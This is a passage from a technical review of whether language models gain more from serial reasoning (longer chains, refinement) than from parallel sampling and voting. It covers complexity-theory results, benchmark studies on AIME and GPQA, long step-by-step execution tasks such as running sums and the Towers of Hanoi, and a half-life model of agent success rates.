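Results were similar for three open-weight reasoning models with 32 billion parameters: Qwen3, s1 and a version of Qwen trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Mirtaheri and colleagues made each model think for 4,096 tokens by replacing any attempt to stop with the word "wait". They then cut the chains off at various lengths and asked for an answer. Accuracy stayed near chance for roughly the first thousand tokens, many of which the models spent describing their approach, and voting over as many as 64 chains did little to improve it. Voting helped once single chains did better than chance. When chains were long enough, adding more of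 them improved accuracy more efficiently than lengthening them. The test used only 32 relabelled versions of one small graph, so the exact positions of the curves are uncertain.

These results show that a model does not need much intelligence to have a very large serial advantage. A four-layer network gains one on this task by learning a search method taught in introductory algorithms courses. The advantage is good evidence that later steps build on earlier ones, but it does not show that the model can decide what to investigate, which is what Ruthenis meant by strategic thinking.

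### Problems that cannot be done in parallel

Liu and colleagues make a broader claim, the Serial Scaling Hypothesis, that progress on many important problems, including reasoning and decision making, requires more serial compute and not just more parallel compute. They call a problem parallel if it belongs to NC (they write TC, another name for the same class) and inherently serial if it does not.

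One example is Rule 110, a row of cells that are each on or off. Eight rules determine each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. Rule 110 can run any computer program, and nobody knows a general way to predict the row's state many steps ahead without working through the steps in between. The same applies to colliding billiard balls, which can also carry out arbitrary computations. Both resemble the problem of finding the output of a given circuit, where each gate's output can be computed only after the outputs of the gates that feed it. If this problem had shallow circuits, so would every problem in P.

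Liu and colleagues also construct environments where an agent's first move is a choice between two circuits, and the better choice depends on how deep a signal travels in each. They prove that even an approximately optimal agent would need serial computation to choose well, assuming that NC and P differ.

Their case that mathematics is serial is weaker. Each quantity in a school word problem depends on earlier ones, as in a circuit, and they infer that harder mathematics is probably serial too. But this comparison only covers the calculation once the dependencies are clear. Most of the difficulty of a research problem may lie in finding the right dependencies, and the comparison does not show that this has to happen in sequence.

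Graph connectivity is not inherently serial by this definition, because circuits of logarithmic depth can solve it. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that transformers can too, if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the graph's size. Some transformer with d layers can handle every graph of up to 2^((d−20)/2) vertices in a single pass. With 32 layers, the limit is 64 vertices, more than the 34 in the sample prompt that Mirtaheri and colleagues print for their reasoning models. The construction needs about n³ extra positions of working space for n vertices, and training may never produce it. Still, the theorem in *Let Me Think!* applies as graphs grow without limit, so it does not by itself explain why a particular model fails on a small one.

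### Many steps with little depth

Diffusion models generate an output by starting from random noise and removing the noise over many steps. Each step uses the result of the previous one, so the process looks serial. Liu and colleagues prove that if each step is a TC⁰ computation, the whole model can reliably solve only TC⁰ problems, even with infinitely many steps.

The reason is that the steps are successive approximations to the same result. If the network has learned its task well, the error from using only T steps falls roughly in proportion to 1/T. A fixed number of steps is therefore enough to make the right answer more likely than not, and a fixed number of constant-depth steps still has constant depth. The proof also assumes that the dimension of the solution space does not grow with the problem. The result fits what others have observed. Image quality stops improving after about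 300 steps, for example, and one language model did about as well with 32 steps as with 1,024.

A step count can therefore exaggerate serial compute. If an agent spends a thousand steps polishing a draft that was nearly final after ten, almost none of the later work depends on discoveries made along the way.

### What the theory leaves open

The theorems on graphs and inherently serial problems depend on unproved assumptions about complexity classes. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, November 2026) proves without such assumptions that slightly longer chains can solve strictly more problems. For any reasonable chain length r(n) of at least n and any ε > 0, some problems can be solved in r(n)^(1+ε) steps but not in r(n). For example, some problems can be solved in n^1.01 steps but not in n.

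Le and colleagues combined known ways for transformers and ordinary computers to simulate each other with a classical theorem that more time lets a computer solve more problems. This showed that chains of length n⁹ can do more than chains of length n. They then narrowed the gap by padding the inputs with meaningless symbols. Their theorem covers deterministic chains, so repeated short chains would be identical and voting over them would achieve nothing. It therefore does not compare one long chain with a vote over short ones. Extending it to random sampling could be difficult, since the corresponding theorems for randomised computers are still incomplete.

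*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) checked seven theories of what a transformer can do in one pass against the performance of trained models. As theory predicted, both small transformers trained for the task and five pretrained models with reasoning switched off failed at graph reachability (deciding whether a path leads from one vertex to another). No theory explained all the results, but predictions that a task would be hard were much more reliable than predictions that it would be easy. Even when a model fails as predicted, the theory can be wrong about why. On one task, the small models could not even fit their training data, which suggests a problem with training rather than depth.

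A model may also need a long chain for a problem that is not deep. In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) studied an abstract model in which each new token can draw on only a small summary of the earlier text and a few individual tokens from it. They proved that reachability in this model requires a number of reasoning tokens at least proportional to the number of edges. GPT-5.2's token use did grow roughly linearly with problem size, and its accuracy fell sharply when the token budget was too small. But the same lower bound holds for deciding whether a string contains more ones than zeros, which a circuit can do with a single majority gate. In such cases, the chain gets around a limit on how much information the model can take in at once. A steep serial curve could therefore result from this limit, without any deep reasoning.

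The theory closest to Ruthenis's idea of fixed-length templates concerns learning. A model that could in principle use a chain of any length may still learn from short examples a method that fails on longer ones. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) prove that when an idealised learner has a fixed vocabulary, its chains are guaranteed to keep working at greater lengths only on problems in TC⁰, so the extra power of long chains is lost. The guarantee extends beyond TC⁰ if the vocabulary can grow with the problem, so that every memory location has its own label, and if the chain records each change to a stored value. Ruthenis's suspicion that a model's reach depends on the lengths it was trained on is therefore reasonable for chains written with a fixed vocabulary, but the limit does not apply to transformers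 in general.

### Searches with answers that are easy to check

Many research problems may involve little depth and a lot of searching, such as looking for a counterexample that can take years to find but only seconds to check. In the extreme case, the search is like trying combinations on a safe, where a wrong combination reveals nothing about the right one. A single worker who keeps a list has an even chance of opening the safe after trying half of the combinations. Isolated workers who choose at random will repeat some, so they need a total of about 0.69 tries per combination for the same chance. That is about 1.4 times as many tries as the single worker needs, whether the safe has a thousand combinations or a billion.

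Even the most capable researcher would fail Ruthenis's second condition on such a problem, because the multiple never grows. Liu and colleagues accept that their hypothesis matters less for problems outside P, where the exponential amount of computation is a bigger obstacle than its depth. Real research usually lies between the safe and the circuit. A failed proof often shows which assumption caused the trouble, and a failed experiment can rule out a whole family of ideas. The serial advantage depends on how much each failure reveals about what to try next, and on whether the model uses that information.

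### Why an ideal serial worker never does worse

Suppose a parallel method makes n attempts and then picks an answer by a vote or with a verifier. A single worker can make the same n attempts one after another, starting afresh each time and noting each answer, and then apply the same vote or verifier. This gives the same chance of success and uses the same total compute, apart from the small amount needed to keep notes. Since the worker may also use a better method, the best serial method with a given amount of compute is at least as good as the best parallel one. The reverse does not hold, because an isolated attempt cannot use a result that another attempt has yet to produce.

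An ideal system's serial curve therefore never falls below its parallel curve on any problem. Matching the parallel curve is no achievement, since a system could do that by starting over n times.

Real chains sometimes lose to parallel sampling, for example on some mathematics benchmarks. When this happens at equal total compute, the cause is how the model uses the length. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reviews methods in which a model produces each new answer after seeing its earlier ones. It finds no earlier demonstration that these methods beat parallel sampling when the model has not been specially trained for them, and several studies found no benefit at all. The paper attributes this to "attractors", answers that a chain keeps returning to. A chain that gives the same answer ten times is no more likely to succeed than a single attempt.

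Training can teach a model to use more of the serial compute its architecture allows. Mirtaheri and colleagues retrained their search-path model on the chains in which it had found a valid route. Over four rounds, its success rate on graphs of depth three rose from 21.16% to 92.02%, and its chains became longer.

The argument requires an accurate measure of compute, and token counts are an imperfect one. Each new token attends to all the earlier ones, so the compute needed for attention grows with the square of the chain's length. One chain of 100,000 tokens involves about five billion pairs of tokens, compared with 500 million for ten chains of 10,000. A worker that clears its context before each new attempt avoids this extra compute, but a model that keeps everything in context does not.

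### Compute and elapsed time

The simulation argument is about total compute, not how long the user has to wait. If each attempt takes an hour, a thousand machines can make a thousand attempts in an hour, while one machine making them in turn would need almost six weeks. For someone with a deadline and plenty of hardware, the parallel method may be the only practical choice, even if it wastes most of the compute.

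Depth sets the minimum running time. If a tenth of the work in a project has to happen in sequence, extra machines can make the project at most ten times faster, a limit known as Amdahl's law. Anyone comparing serial and parallel returns therefore has to state whether they hold compute or time constant. An eight-hour time limit doesn't restrict how many machines can run in parallel, and a fixed token budget doesn't restrict how many hours a serial run can take.

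## Mathematics and science questions at equal token budgets

Researchers have mostly compared serial and parallel compute on short questions with known answers, which take little compute to run and are easy to mark. At equal token budgets, one study found the serial method ahead by as much as 46.7 percentage points, but another found the parallel method ahead by about 22. An ideal serial worker can never do worse than parallel sampling, so the second result must reflect how the models used their extra tokens.

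In 2024, Snell and colleagues compared sampling many answers with revising one answer repeatedly. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) reports that Snell's team found short runs on easy questions and longer runs on hard ones could help more than using a larger model. In early 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues introduced s1, a model fine-tuned on 1,000 questions with reasoning copied from a stronger model. They controlled the length of its reasoning by "budget forcing". When the reasoning reached a set limit, the software ended it and made the model answer. When the model was about to stop early, the software added "Wait" to make it continue. Accuracy rose with length, which encouraged the belief that more thinking always helps.

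### Results that point in opposite directions

*Does Thinking More always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) applied budget forcing to three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, all trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from GSM8K, MATH and the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition. The smallest model normally used about 385 tokens on a GSM8K problem and got 82.2% right. Adding "Wait" to prolong its reasoning raised accuracy to 87.3% at 1,100 tokens, but by 16,000 tokens accuracy had fallen to 70.3%. Spending the same 16,000 tokens on separate chains and taking a majority vote gave about 92%. All three models showed a similar rise and fall on all three benchmarks as their reasoning was prolonged.

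Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, reached the opposite conclusion with five larger open-weight models. They tested the models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME and on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 four-option, graduate-level science questions. In the serial condition, the model answered a question, then repeatedly reread its reasoning to look for errors, for three, six or nine steps in total. In the parallel condition, it wrote the same number of separate chains. Each step or chain could use up to 4,096 tokens, and both conditions decided the result by a vote over all the answers. The serial method won 43 of 45 comparisons, tied one and lost one. Its largest win was with Qwen3-235B on the 2025 AIME, where six steps solved 23 of the 30 problems, compared with 9 for six separate chains.

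Averaging their results over the 15 combinations of model and benchmark gives these curves:

| Steps or chains | Token limit | Serial | Parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12,288 | 60.9% | 48.9% |
| 6 | 24,576 | 69.4% | 53.6% |
| 9 | 36,864 | 69.4% | 55.5% |

The serial method has a large lead, but it gains nothing on average from the last three steps.

Agarwal and colleagues tested eight open-weight models, also on AIME and GPQA questions, and found that no method was best in every case. They sampled several independent chains, without forcing or refining them, and compared a vote over all the chains with votes over only the shortest or only the longest. They also tried beam search, which extends several partial answers at once and keeps the most probable. Widening the beam never improved accuracy and often lowered it. For every type of model, they recommended voting over many chains when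 compute is plentiful.

*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the most recent comparison, gave five inexpensive reasoning models 60 difficult competition problems. It compared a parallel method, in which the model wrote three answers and then picked one, with a serial method, in which the model criticised its answer and revised it if necessary. Each method could use up to four times the tokens allowed for a single answer. Parallel sampling improved four of the five models, and the average gain across all five was 4.0 points. Only two models could hold enough text for the serial method. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 46 correct answers to 48 with revision and 52 with parallel sampling, while Qwen3-Next went from 31 to 30 with either method.

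### How the chain gets longer

A chain can grow because software stops it from ending, because the model goes through rounds of checking, or because the model learned in training to think for longer. These give very different serial curves.

Forced thinking is the weakest of them. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) found that most of the rising curve from s1's method came from cutting chains short. Models that had never trained on long chains produced the same pattern, because a tighter length limit forces more answers before the work is done, and the top of the curve is the model's ordinary performance.

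Adding "Wait" did little to raise accuracy. Wu tested four other models on the 2024 AIME, and the first "Wait" left between 70% and 99% of their answers unchanged. DeepSeek-V3 improved from 28.3% to 30%, and a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs stayed at 77.8%. Some answers went back and forth. When asked whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger, one model first chose 9.11, corrected itself after one "Wait", and returned to 9.11 after another.

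Ghosal and colleagues explain the rise and fall with a simple model in which answers are points on a line. The model's answers follow a normal distribution with variance σ², centred at a distance d from the right answer. The reward is a bell curve of variance τ² around the right answer. The expected reward is then

exp(−d² / 2(σ² + τ²)) / √(2π(σ² + τ²)),

which is highest when σ² + τ² = d². If the answers cluster tightly around a wrong value, spreading them out helps up to that point and then hurts. If they are already centred on the right value, any extra spread hurts. Forced thinking did spread the answers. The entropy of the smallest model's answers on GSM8K, a measure of how varied they are, rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as its chains grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens.

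They conclude that the early gains are an illusion produced by randomness. Randomness explains the later decline well but not the early gain. The model already had 82% of its answers right, so added randomness should have spoiled more answers than it fixed. Near misses also get no credit in mathematics. Some of the rise from 82.2% to 87.3% probably came from the model correcting real mistakes.

*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) finds that reasoning models often reach a correct answer partway through a chain and then abandon it as they continue. Stopping each chain at its first correct answer would have given much better results than letting it finish. This is an upper limit, not a usable method, because it requires knowing the right answer in advance. It also gives a chain credit for any correct guess along the way, much as coverage does for separate attempts.

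Rounds of refinement give a model more direction than a bare "Wait". Sharma and Chopra's instructions for the early rounds begin with "Wait" but then ask the model to find gaps and errors and verify its approach. Whether this works depends on the model's ability to recognise a mistake. In *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters did worse with self-criticism than with a majority vote using the same number of tokens, scoring 72.0% against 78.3% in one setting. Yang and colleagues' two models rarely changed anything. In 120 attempts at revising mathematics answers, they corrected one wrong answer, spoiled one right answer and recovered one that had been cut off when the tokens ran out.

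Refinement can also get stuck. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* tested three refinement methods with three models on mathematics and game puzzles, and 53.8% of runs entered an attractor within their first four answers. Switching between models at random reduced this by about 21 percentage points. The mixed runs found correct answers to 3.3 percentage points more problems than the same number of independent attempts. This measure, coverage, counts a correct answer even if the run later abandons it, and in most cases the mixture retained correct answers less well than the strongest model alone. The result shows that serial methods can reach answers that parallel ones miss, but the gain came from adding a second model that behaves differently, so it is not evidence that any one of these models could have escaped an attractor alone.

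Training produces the most convincing serial gains. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach a 36-billion-parameter model to write a program, judge whether it was correct and refine it using that criticism. On 456 hard programming-contest problems, a single answer took about 60,000 tokens and was right 34% of the time. At 160,000 tokens, refinement reached about 49%, compared with about 45% for separate attempts. Refinement led at every budget tested and levelled off near 55% at about 500,000 tokens. Running 16 separate refinement threads and choosing the best solution raised the score to 61%, using 7.6 million tokens.

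Zhang and colleagues also found that accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of chain length during training. Wu describes a similar curve for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to write longer chains through reinforcement learning. Each point on these curves comes from a later version of the model, which may solve problems better as well as write longer chains, so the curves do not show what one fixed model gains from more time.

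### How many answers become one

The score of a parallel method depends on the rule that picks the final answer, and majority voting often picks a wrong answer on hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting made small models from two families less likely to be right on 56.6% and 65.7% of the GPQA Diamond questions. Agreement among the samples did not predict whether they were correct.

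Drawing more samples does not fix a poor rule for selecting an answer. In *Best-of-Majority* (2025), voting on the 2024 AIME did not improve between 100 and 2,000 samples, and best-of-n tended to get worse. With more samples, an imperfect verifier has more chances to score a wrong answer highly. Letting the model judge its own answers can be even worse. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, models that chose the best of eight samples scored 2.4 to 14.1 points lower than a vote with the same token budget, though the gap was smaller for larger models.

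Yang and colleagues' programming results show how much the score can depend on the rule for choosing among the same programs. Five models each wrote three programs for each of 100 contest problems. Single attempts would have solved 419 of the 500 cases, and at least one of the three programs was correct in 457. When each model read its own three programs and picked one, only 376 of the submissions were correct, 8.6 percentage points worse than a single attempt. Often the model failed to return a choice. Submitting the first available program in those cases raised the total to 437, 3.6 points better than a single attempt. Choosing the program that passed the most public examples raised it to 453, 6.8 points better than a single attempt.

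For Qwen3-Next, changing the selection rule also reverses the comparison with serial compute. Criticism and revision solved 76 of the 100 problems, while parallel sampling solved 75 when the model chose among its programs. But the model had written a correct program for 83 problems, and selection by public examples missed a correct program only four times across all five models. Parallel sampling with that rule therefore solved at least 79.

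Serial methods that produce an answer at every step also need a rule for combining those answers. Sharma and Chopra gave more weight to steps in which the model was more certain of the tokens it wrote. With GPT-OSS-120B on the science questions, a plain vote over six serial steps scored 70.2%, the weighted vote scored 74.2%, and parallel chains scored 71.2%. The parallel score appears to use the same weighting, so it is fairer to compare it with the weighted serial score.

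### Difficulty and post-training

When a GSM8K problem takes only 385 tokens to solve, extending the attempt by another 15,600 tokens adds little. The same budget is enough for about 40 complete attempts, and since most of them will be right, a vote corrects the occasional error. These conditions are nearly ideal for parallel compute. On a hard problem, as in the graph task, short attempts may not get far enough for a vote to help.

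Agarwal and colleagues measured this by comparing short and long chains on the same questions. On easy questions, shorter chains were more accurate for every model. On hard ones, the models differed. Qwen3-32B was right 45% of the time in its longer chains and 22% in its shorter ones, but for DeepSeek-R1 the figures were 48% and 61%. They call models of the first kind long-horizon and those of the second kind short-horizon. (This has nothing to do with METR's time horizons.)

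They attribute the difference to post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a reasoning model. R1 was trained with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that penalises chains of different lengths unevenly. Qwen3 was trained with a later method, GSPO, which they say stays stable over long chains. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. DAPO-32B used a method designed to reduce GRPO's bias and still did no better with longer chains. A 32-billion-parameter model trained to copy R1 counts as long-horizon although R1 does not, and on hard questions it scored 33% with short chains and 34% with long ones. Only Qwen3-32B did much better with longer chains.

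The comparison is also observational, since the models set their own chain lengths. A chain may be long because the model was already failing to solve the problem. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that wrong answers often come with longer chains. Another review, in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), reports that the best chain length becomes shorter as models become more capable, and that some wrong answers come from jumping between approaches without finishing any of them. A model that needs fewer tokens for a question will have a flatter serial curve on it than a weaker model, so a flat curve can be a sign of greater ability.

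### Whether the budgets are equal

Even when both methods get the same total number of tokens, a parallel chain can run out before it finishes. Sharma and Chopra limited each chain to 4,096 tokens, but a serial run could continue in its next step. Agarwal and colleagues tested longer chains, which averaged about 4,000 tokens for GPT-OSS-120B and 4,500 for what appears to be the same version of Qwen3-235B. Eight of these chains used about 32,000 and 36,000 tokens in total, close to the limit for nine of Sharma and Chopra's shorter chains. The table compares the two studies.

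| Model | Questions | Nine chains, 4,096-token limit | Nine serial steps | Vote over eight longer chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2024 | 53.3% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 56.7% | 63.3% | 83.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPQA Diamond | 72.7% | 76.3% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 80.0% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | AIME 2025 | 36.7% | 70.0% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | GPQA Diamond | 69.2% | 79.8% | 70.7% |

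With longer chains, voting overtakes the serial method in three of the four AIME comparisons, most likely because the limit had cut off many of the AIME attempts. If so, much of the reported serial advantage in mathematics came from unfinished attempts. On the science questions, longer chains make little difference, and the serial method stays ahead by 4 and 9 points. But the two studies also used different prompts and providers, and Sharma and Chopra's efficiency figures imply that a run of six chains used only about 4,300 tokens in total, which would leave few chains near the limit. Either those figures cover only part of the experiment or something else lowered the parallel chains' accuracy.

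Serial and parallel runs that write the same number of tokens also use different amounts of computation, because the model must reread all its earlier output at each refinement step. If six steps each use their full 4,096 tokens, the model writes 24,576 tokens but also rereads up to 61,440. Unless the provider stores the results of earlier reading, the serial run processes about three and a half times as many tokens as the parallel one. In addition, attention takes more computation per token as the chain grows.

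Choosing an answer can take as many tokens as writing one. While developing their test, Yang and colleagues saw a model use 58,173 tokens to produce a 255-character criticism. They therefore counted the tokens from every such call toward the budget, which Snell and colleagues, among others, had not done.

Parallel sampling and revision had the same token limit but spent different amounts. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $0.176 per mathematics problem with parallel sampling and $0.096 with revision, compared with $0.051 for a single answer. Over the 60 problems, parallel sampling produced six more correct answers than the single-answer baseline, at an extra cost of about $1.25 each, and revision produced two more, at about $1.35 each. These prices are rough because the extra answers are so few, but they suggest that parallel sampling did better mainly because it spent more.

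### What short questions can tell the diagnostic

Contestants have three hours for the 15 problems in an AIME paper, or about 12 minutes each, and a problem of that size can benefit from only a limited amount of work. Once a model has the right answer, further steps can only confirm it or replace it with a wrong one, so every serial curve on these benchmarks must eventually flatten. A flat curve may mean that the model has reached the limit of its ability or that the question needs no more work. These benchmarks therefore cannot test Ruthenis's first condition, that the difficulty of solvable problems should keep growing with serial compute.

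These results provide a little evidence on the second condition, the multiple of compute that parallel attempts need to match a serial run. In Sharma and Chopra's averages, nine parallel chains scored lower than three serial steps, so the multiple was more than three. Nobody ran enough chains to see whether it grows. In a separate test with Qwen3-30B on the science questions, Sharma and Chopra raised the budget from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens and made both methods use all of it. The serial method stayed between 6.6 and 8.9 points ahead, and the two curves had similar shapes. This steady lead suggests a roughly constant saving in compute, whereas the diagnostic requires a growing one.

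The benchmarks also leave the strongest models little room to improve. Yang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 one attempt at each of their 60 mathematics problems, and it solved 57, so extra compute could have added at most three. The matched-budget results therefore come almost entirely from smaller or cheaper models, many of which had little training in using a long chain.

If each parallel attempt has enough tokens to finish and a good rule picks the answer, a serial win on such questions still shows that the model can find and repair some of its own errors, as Zhang and colleagues' model did after training. But someone else chose the question, made sure it had an answer and kept it small enough to settle in one session, and Ruthenis's test was about whether a model can manage without that help.

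## Long execution tasks: when reliability, not insight, produces serial gains

Tasks with hundreds of dependent steps give a long run much more to do than competition questions, but a model can do well on them simply by making few mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) measures the ability to avoid mistakes on its own, using a task that requires no planning or discovery.

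The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives one or more words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. If "chair" stands for −30, a total of 50 becomes 20. Because the words serve as the plan and the dictionary supplies all the knowledge, the model only has to carry out the plan, an ability Sinha and colleagues call execution.

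The first experiment tested seven open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Each model received one word per turn and answered without a chain of thought. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step, yet the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Larger models completed more turns before making a mistake, although the task needs no knowledge that the smaller ones lack.

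Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain of thought, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, managed no more than six, while its reasoning version, R1, managed over 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 384, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and GPT-5 2,176. These models are now more than a year old, but the gap shows how much a chain of thought can help when the only thing to work out is the next sum.

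The depth of the problem does not explain this advantage. Constant-depth circuits can add a list of numbers, so a transformer could in principle learn to do it in one pass. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with products of 2 × 2 matrices, which theorists believe such circuits cannot compute in general. The models again got much further with a chain of thought, and could not multiply even two matrices without it.

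### What 99% accuracy per step buys

If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and never repairs a mistake, it completes t steps with probability pᵗ. Setting this equal to a success rate s gives the longest task that the model completes at that rate:

H = ln s / ln p.

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half of the time | Chance of completing 693 steps |
|---|---|---|
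| 99% | 69 | 0.09% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 50% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 93% |

Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, but it makes the achievable task ten times longer. The paper's title refers to this effect, in which progress can appear to slow on short tasks while it continues at full speed on long ones.

The same arithmetic can produce a huge serial advantage. Suppose a model is 99% accurate on each step when it answers quickly, and 99.9% accurate when it spends ten times as many tokens per step to check its work. On a 693-step task, one careful run succeeds half of the time. The same compute allows ten quick runs, which have about a 0.9% chance of at least one success. Even with a perfect verifier, it would take about 730 quick runs to match the careful one, or 73 times the compute. If the task is twice as long, the careful run succeeds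 25% of the time, and matching it takes more than 320,000 quick runs, or about 32,000 times the compute. A multiple that grows like this would satisfy Ruthenis's second condition, even though the gain comes only from adding more carefully.

The calculation assumes that every mistake is fatal, but a model can also become more reliable by fixing its mistakes. If it makes mistakes on 1% of steps and fixes nine out of ten of them, only 0.1% of steps end in an error. Its success rate is then the same as that of a model that makes mistakes on only 0.1% of steps and fixes none. Ruthenis was interested in the ability to correct course, but the success rate alone does not distinguish that ability from plain accuracy.

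### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

In practice, accuracy per step fell as the run went on for the models that answered without a chain of thought. Sinha and colleagues considered two possible explanations, the growing length of the text and the model's own errors in it. To separate them, they replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, set the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as right if it updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong.

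Models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors, but their accuracy dropped steadily as the share of wrong answers in the history increased. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning, and larger models were no less prone to it. It may occur because language models learn to continue a text in the same way, and a text full of errors is most likely to continue with another error.

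Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation. The software also removed their reasoning from earlier turns, which may have reduced the influence of old mistakes. Showing the other models only the most recent turns reduced self-conditioning too. Telling them to recheck their totals worked less well, because the checks used up context and sometimes introduced new errors.

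Removing old reasoning can also make a run fail. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a 32-character code. The model had to make 196 tool calls in order and copy four large numbers correctly from each call to the next. With one provider, 34 runs produced a code and 21 of those codes were right, which corresponds to about 99.75% accuracy per call. Another 71 runs with that provider produced no code, some because the experimenters stopped them during development. Counting all 71 as failures would lower the per-call accuracy to 99.2%. When Pai and Xian removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context, the success rate fell sharply. The MD5 runs probably relied on work that the model had recorded only in its reasoning, whereas the running total contains everything the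 next sum requires.

Some of the failures were also systematic. Seven long runs skipped the same eight rounds of the procedure, and none of the successful runs did. The formula pᵗ treats errors as independent, so it does not describe a mistake that a model repeats at the same place.

### Voting on runs and voting on steps

Sinha and colleagues tested whether parallel compute could replace the chain of thought. At each turn, they sampled direct answers from Gemma3-12B until the total tokens matched the average length of its chain of thought, then took the most common answer. With two words per turn, voting was only slightly better than a single direct answer. It was worse than a larger model answering directly and far worse than the same model with a chain of thought. They call this evidence preliminary because it comes from one fairly small model.

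Voting produced a very different result in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Earlier reasoning models, working alone, had failed beyond five or six disks. Meyerson and colleagues made a separate call to GPT-4.1-mini for every move, and told it the strategy, the current position and the previous move. They sampled answers until one was three votes ahead of any other, then passed the position from that answer to the next call. They also discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because these were more often wrong. The system made all the moves without an error.

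If a right answer with probability p competes against a single wrong one, the first to lead by k votes is right with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

With a per-step accuracy of p = 99% and a required lead of k = 3 votes, the vote picks the wrong answer about once in a million steps. A 693-step run then succeeds 99.9% of the time, compared with 0.09% for a single run without voting, and uses about three times as many tokens. Three separate runs without voting would use about as many tokens as the voted run but succeed less than 0.3% of the time, even with a perfect verifier. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the task's length.

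Sampling can therefore improve reliability, but only if the votes are frequent enough. For the same winning margin, voting after every m steps takes 1/pᵐ⁻¹ times as much compute as voting after every step. At 99% accuracy per step, this is 2.7 times as much for blocks of 100 steps and about 1,000 times as much for blocks of 693. Voting after each step is a serial process that uses some parallel compute at each step. Every vote starts from the result of the one before, so the process as a whole isn't parallel compute in the diagnostic's sense.

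Sinha and colleagues also voted at every turn, so how often they voted doesn't explain why voting helped so little. A more likely reason is that Gemma3 answered without writing out any reasoning and saw its whole history, while GPT-4.1-mini could reason briefly about each move and saw only the current position. A vote removes an error only if the model usually gets that step right. In a trial on 10,000 moves, two runs of GPT-4.1-mini never both got the same move wrong. *LEAD* (2026) also finds that models need to split long puzzles into small parts to stay accurate, but recommends keeping enough context for the model to notice errors.

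The experimenters knew the steps of both the running sum and the Towers of Hanoi in advance. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy to separate execution from insight. They leave open how a system could find a good way to divide up a task for itself, which is much of the work in research.

### The half-life model

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied similar arithmetic to METR's time horizons. Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate on a task of human length t is then

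S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

where h is the 50% time horizon, which acts like the half-life of a radioactive atom. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes, which implies a 1.2% chance of failure per human minute. One explanation for such a pattern is that a task consists of many parts, and the agent must get every one of them right because it rarely recovers from a mistake.

The model predicts that doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, and that the 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is 0.25 times its 50% horizon. The difference from the prediction is within the margin of error. Ord judged that the model's curve, which has one adjustable parameter, fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own two-parameter curve, but he had not yet compared them formally.

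People did not fit the pattern. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant failure rate would predict a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at repairing earlier failures. The difference could also come from averaging over people of different ability.

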